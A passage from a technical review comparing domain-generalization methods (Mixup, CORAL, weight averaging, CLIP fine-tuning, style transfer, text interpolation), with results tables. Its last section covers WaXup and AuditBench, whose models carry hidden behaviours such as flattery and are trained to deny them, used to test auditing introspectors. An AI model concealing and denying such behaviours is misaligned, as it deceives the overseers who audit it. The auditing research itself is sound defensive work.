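| CORAL | 64.4 ± 0.4 | 64.4 ± 0.4 | 67.7 ± 0.2 | −2.1 | −1.1 |

Combining Mixup with a moving average gives a slightly larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, while averaging does not improve CORAL. With 20 runs, all three kinds of training perform within half a point of each other.

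None of the four interactions is clearly different from zero. Ramé and colleagues call the ± values standard deviations in one place and standard errors in another. If they are standard errors, the moving-average interactions are +1.0 ± 1.5 for Mixup and −2.1 ± 1.4 for CORAL. If they are standard deviations over three repetitions, the uncertainties shrink to about 0.9 and 0.8, but CORAL's interaction is still just short of significance because there are so few repetitions.

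Most of the uncertainty comes from the score of plain training without averaging. CORAL alone improves on that score by 1.5 points here, but in DomainBed it did so by 4.0 points on the same domain, from 61.3% to 65.3%. Comparing only the averaged networks avoids this problem. Among these, Mixup beats plain training by 1.2 points with a moving average, which is more than three standard errors, but by only 0.5 ± 0.6 points with an average of 20 runs.

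The choice of dataset probably makes both methods look better than they would on other datasets, since both beat plain training on OfficeHome in DomainBed. An experiment on one OfficeHome domain can't show whether averaging would recover the accuracy Mixup loses relative to plain training on PACS and DomainNet.

#### SWAD with CORAL

Cha and colleagues tested CORAL more broadly, combining it with SWAD on all five datasets. The table shows how many points CORAL adds to plain training when neither uses weight averaging and when both use SWAD.

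| Dataset | CORAL's gain without SWAD | CORAL's gain with SWAD | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| VLCS | +1.3 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| OfficeHome | +2.2 | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| TerraIncognita | +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| DomainNet | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Average | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 |

Combining CORAL with SWAD gives the highest average accuracy in the study, 67.3%, and Cha and colleagues take this as a sign that flatness and alignment are complementary. But the interaction is negative on every dataset, meaning that the two methods together gain less than the sum of their separate gains. On average, CORAL's benefit is about two thirds smaller when SWAD is also used. The average interaction is −0.9 ± 0.5, assuming the published errors are independent.

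Differences in tuning may explain some of the loss. CORAL without averaging was tuned with DomainBed's full hyperparameter search, while CORAL with SWAD used default settings. The combination might have done better with a penalty weight chosen for it. The different number of training steps on DomainNet should matter less, because its effect cancels out if longer training helps CORAL and plain training equally.

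SAM shows the same pattern more strongly, with an average interaction of −2.6 points. The decomposition's prediction has some support for SAM, because Ramé and colleagues found that it makes checkpoints more alike. CORAL may do the same, which would explain both its negative interaction here and its failure to gain from a moving average on Art.

#### Mixup, CutMix and stronger augmentation

Cha and colleagues also compared SWAD with Mixup and with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and blends the labels according to area. On PACS, plain training scored 85.3% on unseen domains, Mixup 84.8%, CutMix 83.8% and SWAD 87.1%. On new images from the training domains, all three methods beat plain training, and CutMix (97.6%) nearly matched SWAD (97.7%). Mixup and CutMix therefore improved accuracy within the training domains but reduced it on unseen ones. Cha and colleagues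 did not combine either method with SWAD in this experiment, so it does not show how mixing and weight averaging interact.

A related experiment joins averaging with strong augmentation instead of mixing. Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, produced a mildly and a strongly altered version of each image, using changes such as rotation, shear and contrast. They kept the strong version only if it had the higher value of

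$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-\lambda\,\ell(f_{\tilde\theta}(x),y).$$

Here $\theta$ are the current weights, $\tilde\theta$ is their running average, $\ell$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The rule favours images that are difficult for the current network but that the averaged network can still classify. The assumption is that such images are new but have kept their content.

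Either the current or the averaged weights can be used at the end of training. Over the five DomainBed datasets, the current weights scored 65.2% and the averaged weights 67.0%, against 64.2% for plain training, so averaging added more (1.8 points) than augmentation (1.0). Measuring the interaction between the two also requires a plain run with the same kind of averaging, which the main comparison lacks. A rough substitute is the moving average's gain over plain training in other runs, which was 2.5 points in Arpit and colleagues' and 2.0 in Ramé and colleagues'. Subtracting these from 1.8 would give an interaction of −0.7 or −0.2, so there is no sign that strong augmentation makes averaging more effective.

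### Using mixing to make the averaged models differ

One can also use Mixup in only some of the 20 runs being averaged, so that the networks learn different features and make different errors. Mixup can then improve the average as long as the networks trained with it are about as good as those trained without it and misclassify different images.

For example, suppose plain networks overestimate the probability of "horse" for a certain sketch by 0.2 on average, while Mixup networks underestimate it by 0.2. Averaging more networks of only one kind leaves the error at 0.2, but averaging the two kinds equally removes it. Weight averaging still requires compatible weights, and networks trained with different objectives may not have them.

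Ramé and colleagues found that runs with different objectives, such as Mixup and CORAL, are compatible for weight averaging, at least on the Art domain, and that two such runs differ more in their features than two plain runs do. The table compares pools of different kinds of runs. The larger average combines runs from three different splits of the training data, which also adds some diversity.

| Runs in the average | Standard average | Larger average |
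|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 67.7 |
| Mixup only | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 68.4 |
| CORAL only | 67.7 ± 0.2 | 68.2 |
| Plain and Mixup | 67.9 ± 0.7 | 68.9 |
| Plain and CORAL | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 68.7 |
| Plain, Mixup and CORAL | 68.4 ± 0.4 | 69.1 |

Each pool is at least as accurate as its best ingredient, and the pool of all three is the most accurate. In the standard average, this pool beats the mean of its ingredients by 0.8 points and the best ingredient by 0.6.

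These differences are small enough that the number of networks averaged could explain most of them. An average of one kind of run uses 20 networks in the standard version and 60 in the larger one, and tripling the number raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points with the same objective. Ramé and colleagues don't state how many runs went into the mixed pools. If each objective contributed 20 runs to the standard pool, most of the apparent benefit of diversity could come from the pool's size. Comparing a mixed pool of 20 runs in total with 20 runs of each single kind would settle this.

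*DART* (2023), short for Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training, builds on the same idea with augmentations. It trains several copies of a network, called branches, each with its own augmentation. One branch might use CutMix while another uses Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. It then averages the branches' weights and repeats the process. The baseline, called mixed training, is a single network trained on all the augmentations, with a running average of its weights. This is a good control because both methods train on the same kinds of altered image and average weights, but differ in whether the augmentations are spread over separate branches.

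DART also works when every branch uses the same augmentation, because random batches and the order of the images already make the branches differ. The benefit of averaging branches therefore doesn't depend on mixing, but using different augmentations, which can include mixing, improves the results further. These experiments used CIFAR-100, whose test images come from the same source as the training images, so they don't show how much the extra diversity helps on an unseen domain.

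### Later baselines

Weight averaging is now part of the baseline that a new method has to beat. *ERM++* includes it, and recent specialized methods score higher when built on ERM++ than on plain training. However, the specialized part may add less to ERM++ than it does to plain training. The results for CORAL and SWAD show that a combination can set a record even when most of the gain from one method disappears.

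In *High-Rate Mixout*, Aminbeidokhti, Rapela Medeiros and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefit of many training runs from one by using Mixout. At every training step, Mixout temporarily resets a random selection of the weights to their pretrained values and trains the rest. Despite its name, it doesn't mix training examples. For domain generalization, resetting 80% of the weights worked best for a ResNet-50, and 90% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. In the ResNet, whole convolutional filters are reset together because neighbouring weights carry overlapping information.

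The argument for DiWA also applies to Mixout. Each random selection of weights to reset defines a slightly different network, and if these networks are close together, their average behaves like an ensemble. The resets also keep the networks close by holding the weights near the pretrained ones. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues report accuracy comparable to or better than that of ensembles and weight averages of 18 separately trained networks on the five DomainBed datasets, with the clearest advantage on TerraIncognita. Mixout also reduces gradient computation by up to 45%, because most weights are fixed at any given step.

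If one run that stays close to its pretrained weights can match 18 averaged runs, DiWA's results may depend less on averaging many runs than on the starting point those runs share. Mixup could still make separate runs more diverse, but that diversity would help less than the Art experiment suggests.

An experiment in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) also suggests that the pretrained weights matter. It started from two versions of CLIP that had each been trained further on ImageNet. Their mean accuracies across three shifted versions of ImageNet were 41.3% and 41.9%, and a simple average of their weights reached 43.6%. The original CLIP scored 47.2%. Model Stock, an earlier method that moves the averaged weights part of the way back towards the original, scored 48.9% and was also the most accurate on ImageNet itself. In this case, staying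 near the pretrained network gave about five points more than averaging alone, without any mixing or invariance objective.

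## Larger pretrained models, text and other kinds of data

Most of the experiments so far started from a ResNet with ImageNet weights. Newer systems often start from larger models, many pretrained on images and captions from the web. On these models, weight averaging still helps and CORAL's small advantage disappears, but few experiments have tested Mixup directly. Results on text and on model weights are more favourable to mixing, although much of the gain on text again seems to come from rebalancing the data.

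### CLIP on the DomainBed datasets

Large pretrained models leave little room for mixing methods to improve accuracy on PACS. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trains a linear classifier on features from several such models, pooling the training domains. With CLIP, average accuracy on the unseen domain rose from 95.0% for a small version to 98.6% for a large one. With DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, it rose from 87.6% to 96.1%. Giving the classifier a description of each image's domain, such as "a pencil sketch", usually helped, but made little difference for the largest models.

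Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights gives very different results. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, fine-tuned a mid-sized CLIP on five DomainBed datasets. They also tested it "zero-shot", without any fine-tuning, by matching each image to the closest of a set of short texts, one per class. The last two columns split the test images by how close the pretrained model placed them to the text for their correct class.

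| Method | All images | Well matched to their label | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain training | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| Moving average of weights | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| MIRO and moving average | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

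Plain fine-tuning made CLIP worse. On PACS, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 85.2%, about the same as a ResNet-50 scores in DomainBed. The moving average gained 8.1 points over plain fine-tuning, compared with about 2.5 for a ResNet-50. However, it ended only 2.1 points above the zero-shot model, so most of its gain probably comes from limiting the damage that fine-tuning does to the pretrained features.

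The results for MIRO support this. MIRO directly protects the original CLIP features by keeping the network's features close to them. Its interaction with the moving average is −5.4 points over all images, which suggests that the two methods' benefits largely overlap. On the poorly matched images, where CLIP had less useful knowledge to protect, the interaction is only −1.2 points.

CORAL led by an average of 1.3 points with a ResNet-50, but with CLIP it trailed by an average of 0.5 points, and by two points on PACS. The scores have no error bars. Teterwak and colleagues also used recommended settings instead of searching for the best ones, so a weaker penalty might have done better. They did not test a mixing method, and there seems to be no comparison of Mixup or MixStyle with plain training on CLIP under the full DomainBed protocol.

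TerraIncognita would suit such a test better than PACS. The zero-shot model scored 33.2% on TerraIncognita's wildlife photos, and the best fine-tuning method, CLIPood, reached 58.5%. A model that also trained on photos from the test cameras scored 92.4%.

### Test domains in the pretraining data

CLIP's pretraining data contain many sketches, so sketches aren't an unseen domain for it even when the PACS sketches are held out during fine-tuning. To measure how much this matters, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, as natural photos, renditions (drawings, paintings and other graphics) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers that sorted about 200 million images. At a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of these, or roughly 16 million, were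 renditions.

They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and tested each version on natural photos and on renditions.

| Pretraining images | Accuracy on natural photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photos only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Natural photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

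Removing renditions from the pretraining data nearly halved accuracy on renditions and barely affected accuracy on photos. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues also removed test images that belonged to the wrong domain, accuracy on renditions was 17.8% without renditions in the pretraining data and 39.6% with them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets between 4 million and 57 million images, so it is probably similar for larger ones.

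By the same strict classifier, at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, about 5,000 pictures, are also renditions. Even the older ResNet experiments therefore started from networks trained on some drawings, though far fewer than CLIP was.

Having similar images in the pretraining data doesn't guarantee good performance. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION for the nearest match to each test image and found that a close match predicted accuracy only weakly. How well the pretrained model matched an image to its class name predicted accuracy much better, even after fine-tuning. This is partly expected, because CLIP uses the same match to classify images before fine-tuning. Images that match their class names poorly are also harder in general. Objects in them tend to be smaller, and accuracy on them was 15 points lower than on the others even with training data from the test domain. Low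 accuracy on these images therefore partly reflects their general difficulty, not just failure on an unseen domain.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled the exposure more finely by training CLIP on chosen combinations of domains and classes. They found that variety among the training domains was essential for doing well on a domain entirely absent from training. Training on only some classes from the test domain can help less than leaving that domain out. For example, a model trained on sketches of some classes can do worse on sketches of the other classes than a model trained on no sketches. These findings support the idea that varied domains help, which is one reason for mixing, but the variety came from real domains, not blends.

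Retraining CLIP for every question is too expensive for most researchers. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make an existing CLIP forget DomainNet. They trained its image encoder to make DomainNet images indistinguishable from random noise while continuing ordinary training on other captioned images. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, compared with 57.2% after the ordinary training alone. But ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, and the ordinary training accounts for only 2.2 points of that drop. Because the method did some general damage to the model, the result only approximates a CLIP trained without sketches.

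### Invariance training on pretrained models

Son and colleagues also tested invariance training on CLIP. Applying an adversarial objective like DANN's directly to the encoder gave lower accuracy than standard fine-tuning. Their explanation is that CLIP's features contain useful knowledge about many domains, and training the encoder to hide the domain removes some of it. As in the earlier example of dogs and horses, a network that can tell an image is a sketch can correct for the thicker lines.

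CLIP-DCA keeps domain information in the encoder and removes it only from the final output used for classification. It adds a second output that learns to describe an image's style, then penalizes correlation between corresponding entries of the two outputs. To cover enough styles, it uses 512 generated by a language model, with eight images in each style from an image generator. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, CLIP-DCA did better than other robust fine-tuning methods on the datasets least like ImageNet, and about the same on the rest.

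Son and colleagues also scored how far each of 33 test datasets was from ImageNet, once by its images and once by its class names. Performance after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.10 with the image score, −0.61 with the class-name score and −0.76 with the average of the two. The image gap alone therefore barely predicted how well the fine-tuned model would do. Unlike the datasets in DomainBed, these differ in their classes as well as their domains, so the class names may matter more here.

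Fine-tuning can also make good pretrained features less robust in medical imaging. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) starts from anatomix, a pretrained model whose features are fairly stable across types of scan. Fine-tuning either the whole model or only its decoder did worse on every dataset than the study's own method, which keeps the pretrained features frozen. As with CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve features that are useful only outside the training domains.

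### Changing styles in transformers

MixStyle was designed for convolutional networks and may have less effect in a vision transformer, which processes images differently. Changing the image before it enters the network is one way to avoid this problem.

Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, trained models on computer-generated driving scenes and tested them on three collections of real ones. Their method, StyleMixDG, gives each training image the channel statistics of a randomly chosen painting and converts the result back into pixels. It uses 10,000 paintings, several versions of each image and random colour changes. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over 19 classes such as road and pedestrian.

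| Training images | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S/16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| With colour changes | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| StyleMixDG | 40.7 | 40.0 |

The full method gained 9.2 points on the ResNet and 4.9 on the transformer. Most of the gap between these gains comes from simple colour changes, which helped the ResNet much more. Painting styles added 2.8 points to the ResNet and 3.6 to the transformer, so their benefit does not appear to be limited to convolutional networks. The table has no error bars, and both networks are small by current standards.

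Using a ResNet-18, Eisenhardt and colleagues also found that styles taken from paintings worked better than styles taken from the real street photos in the test collections. This is probably because paintings are more varied, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any particular texture. If style transfer helped mainly by bringing the training images closer to the test domain, the street photos should have been the better source.

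#### A small test on knots

Nie and Yue (2026), in *Physical Knot Classification Beyond Accuracy*, tested MixStyle on a ResNet-50 and on Swin-T, a transformer. They trained the networks to recognize ten kinds of knot from 768 photos of loosely tied ropes, then tested them on 480 photos of tight knots. MixStyle raised the ResNet's accuracy from 93.96% to 95.63%. Swin-T scored 97.08% with MixStyle and 97.50% without it. Mixing Fourier amplitudes, as FACT does, performed less well.

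The ResNet's improvement amounts to eight photos and the transformer's loss to two. Nie and Yue treat differences below about two points as sampling uncertainty. In their main results, the plain ResNet-50 averages 95.83% over three runs, slightly more than the 95.63% with MixStyle, so the apparent gain may only reflect a weak baseline run. The shift is also unusual because tightening a knot changes its shape more than its style, so MixStyle could help only indirectly, by making the network rely less on appearance. The results don't show whether transformers benefit less from style mixing.

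### Mixing text

Researchers can apply mixup to text by blending vectors from a language model, because they can't average the words directly. There is no word halfway between "dog" and "horse". They can blend the vectors the model first assigns to each word, or the single vector that can represent the whole sentence after several layers. Blending whole-sentence vectors is simpler, because the two sentences don't need to have the same length or word order.

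*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) uses sentence vectors to weaken misleading cues. One of its tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, this is usually true when the two sentences share many words, so a model can learn to count shared words. It then fails on a pair such as "the dog chased the horse" and "the horse chased the dog".

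Their method, InterpoLL, works in three steps:

1. Train a small model on the task. Call the examples it gets right the majority and those it gets wrong the minority, on the assumption that a small model relies on the misleading cue.
2. Pair each majority example with a random minority example of the same class.
3. Blend their sentence vectors, $z=(1-\lambda)z_{\text{maj}}+\lambda z_{\text{min}}$, with $\lambda$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and keep the label.

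Suppose the vector holds two numbers, one for meaning and one for shared words. Majority examples are $(1,1)$ when the second sentence follows and $(0,0)$ when it doesn't, and minority examples are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Mixing in the minority example of the same class at the average weight of 0.25 turns the majority examples into $(1,0.75)$ and $(0,0.25)$. The classes still differ by 1 in meaning, but their difference in shared words has halved to 0.5.

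This resembles LISA's intra-label rule but doesn't require group labels. The table compares the methods using BERT, a language model from 2018. The first column uses sentence pairs where counting shared words fails, and the second gives the lowest accuracy on any group of online comments. The last column averages results on six tasks from GLUE-X, which tests models on text from new domains.

| Method | Misleading word overlap | Comments, minority group | New domains |
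|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.4% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Mixup | 69.3% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| LISA | 72.2% | 70.7% | – |
| InterpoLL | 75.6% | 73.9% | 72.4% |

Mixup with random pairs helped when the problem was a misleading cue, but not on new domains. InterpoLL helped in both cases. It also improved all eight larger models tested, by 5.4 to 6.7 points on average over five test sets. These models cover the three main designs: encoders such as RoBERTa, encoder-decoders (T5) and decoders that generate text from left to right (GPT-2). The largest has about 3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how InterpoLL would affect current models, which are far larger.

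Part of InterpoLL's gain may come from giving minority examples more influence, as in the resampling explanation. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong, without blending any examples. It scored 71.8% on misleading word overlap and 69.9% on the comments, and its gains over plain training were 71% and 62% as large as InterpoLL's. The comparison is approximate because the two methods select and weight examples differently. A direct test would use InterpoLL's pairs without blending them.

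Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a second model could recover the misleading cue from the sentence vectors, with a higher score meaning easier recovery. For word overlap, the score was 2.9 after plain training, 2.7 after InterpoLL and 3.9 after Just Train Twice. InterpoLL therefore hardly changed how much information about the cue the vectors contained, while Just Train Twice increased it and still improved accuracy. A classifier can ignore a cue that its features still contain, just as it can ignore information about the domain.

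When Korakakis and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training labels for the sentence-pair task, the accuracy of plain training on ordinary test data fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, while InterpoLL scored 64.8%. A drop this large from so little noise is hard to believe, so the comparison under noise deserves little weight.

#### When the source predicts the label

Text collections often combine several sources with different proportions of each label. One hospital might contribute notes chosen because they mention drug abuse, while another contributes a random sample. A model can then learn to recognize the first hospital's abbreviations instead of mentions of drug abuse. Tan and colleagues' benchmark, DeconDTN-Toolkit, creates this problem deliberately. In training, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other have the positive label. The hardest test with reported scores reverses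 these proportions. Both sources appear in training, so this is correlation shift without an unseen domain.

Tan and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method and repeated the best setting five times. The tasks are to find mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predict from hospital notes whether a patient will die, and detect hate speech. The scores are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
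|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| Mixup | 84% | 37% | 52% | 58% |
| CORAL | 85% | 40% | 49% | 58% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| LISA | 87% | 42% | 56% | 62% |
| Repeating rare combinations | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Discarding common combinations | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

Mixup, CORAL and IRM gained one or two points on average, less than the usual spread between runs. LISA gained five, but balancing the combinations of source and label gained seven or eight. Plain training still did poorly with a better stopping point, even when Tan and colleagues used test scores to choose it. LISA roughly matched balancing on three further datasets, where the misleading attribute was a patient's sex, the race mentioned in a comment or the genre of a text.

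These results agree with the earlier ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where balancing also did at least as well as blending. InterpoLL is most useful when nobody has recorded the source, because balancing then requires guessing the groups first.

### Model weights as data

Mixup can also be applied to datasets whose examples are models. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) does this to help auditors find out what a language model learned during fine-tuning. The method starts with many "experts", copies of one base model fine-tuned for different tasks or behaviours, each with a written description. It trains an "introspector", a small set of extra weights that can be added to any expert. With the introspector added, the expert should correctly answer a question such as "What task have you been finetuned on?"

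For the introspector, an expert's weights $\theta$ are the input and the description is the label. Collecting experts is expensive, so WaXup creates more by blending pairs:

$$\tilde\theta=\lambda\theta_i+(1-\lambda)\theta_j.$$

Blends of this kind usually still work because the experts share a starting point, as the models in weight averaging do. To supply a label, Boëlle and colleagues either weight the losses on the two descriptions by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, much as Mixup does, or ask a language model to combine the descriptions into one.

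Their second test used 987 experts trained on ordinary language tasks, such as translation. They changed the experts' rank between training and testing. Rank is the number of independent directions in which fine-tuning can change each weight matrix. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Rank of training experts | Rank of test experts | Without blending | WaXup | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
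| 1 | 1 | 3.95 | 4.24 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 64 | 3.89 | 4.19 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 64 | 4.60 | 4.84 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 1 | 4.53 | 4.78 | 0.25 |

WaXup helped in every row, but no more under shift than without shift. The shift was mild, lowering the scores obtained without blending by less than 0.1. Boëlle and colleagues say that WaXup's advantage generally grows under shift, and they report this trend in their first test, on hidden topics of conversation. Its advantage also grew with the number of training experts when the test experts had used a different learning rate or number of training passes. In this second test, the test experts' tasks also appeared in training, so the test measured robustness to new ways of fine-tuning, not to new tasks.

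The study compared WaXup with two other ways of varying the inputs, a control that many mixing papers lack. Adding random noise to the experts' weights made little difference or slightly lowered the grades, and scaling each expert's changes up or down helped only a little. WaXup did better than both, so its benefit doesn't come merely from making the inputs more varied.

The hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as flattery, and extra training to deny them. Without blending, the introspector soon memorized the 520 other models it trained on, and its accuracy at identifying the AuditBench behaviours peaked after about 300 steps. When blends made up 75% of the training examples, accuracy kept rising and peaked 4.7 points higher. This is a relative improvement of 31%, which implies that peak accuracy rose from about 15% to only about 20%.

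The gain depended strongly on how the model had acquired the hidden behaviour. It was 7.3 points for models that learned the behaviour from example conversations and learned to deny it through KTO, a method that trains on good and bad answers. It was only 0.36 points for models that learned the behaviour from artificial documents and had the same denial training. Boëlle and colleagues suspect that this last group is too far from the training experts, because even the ordinary introspector barely improved on using no introspector. They recommend adding experts made by more varied kinds of fine-tuning, since blending can only recombine behaviours that the experts already have.
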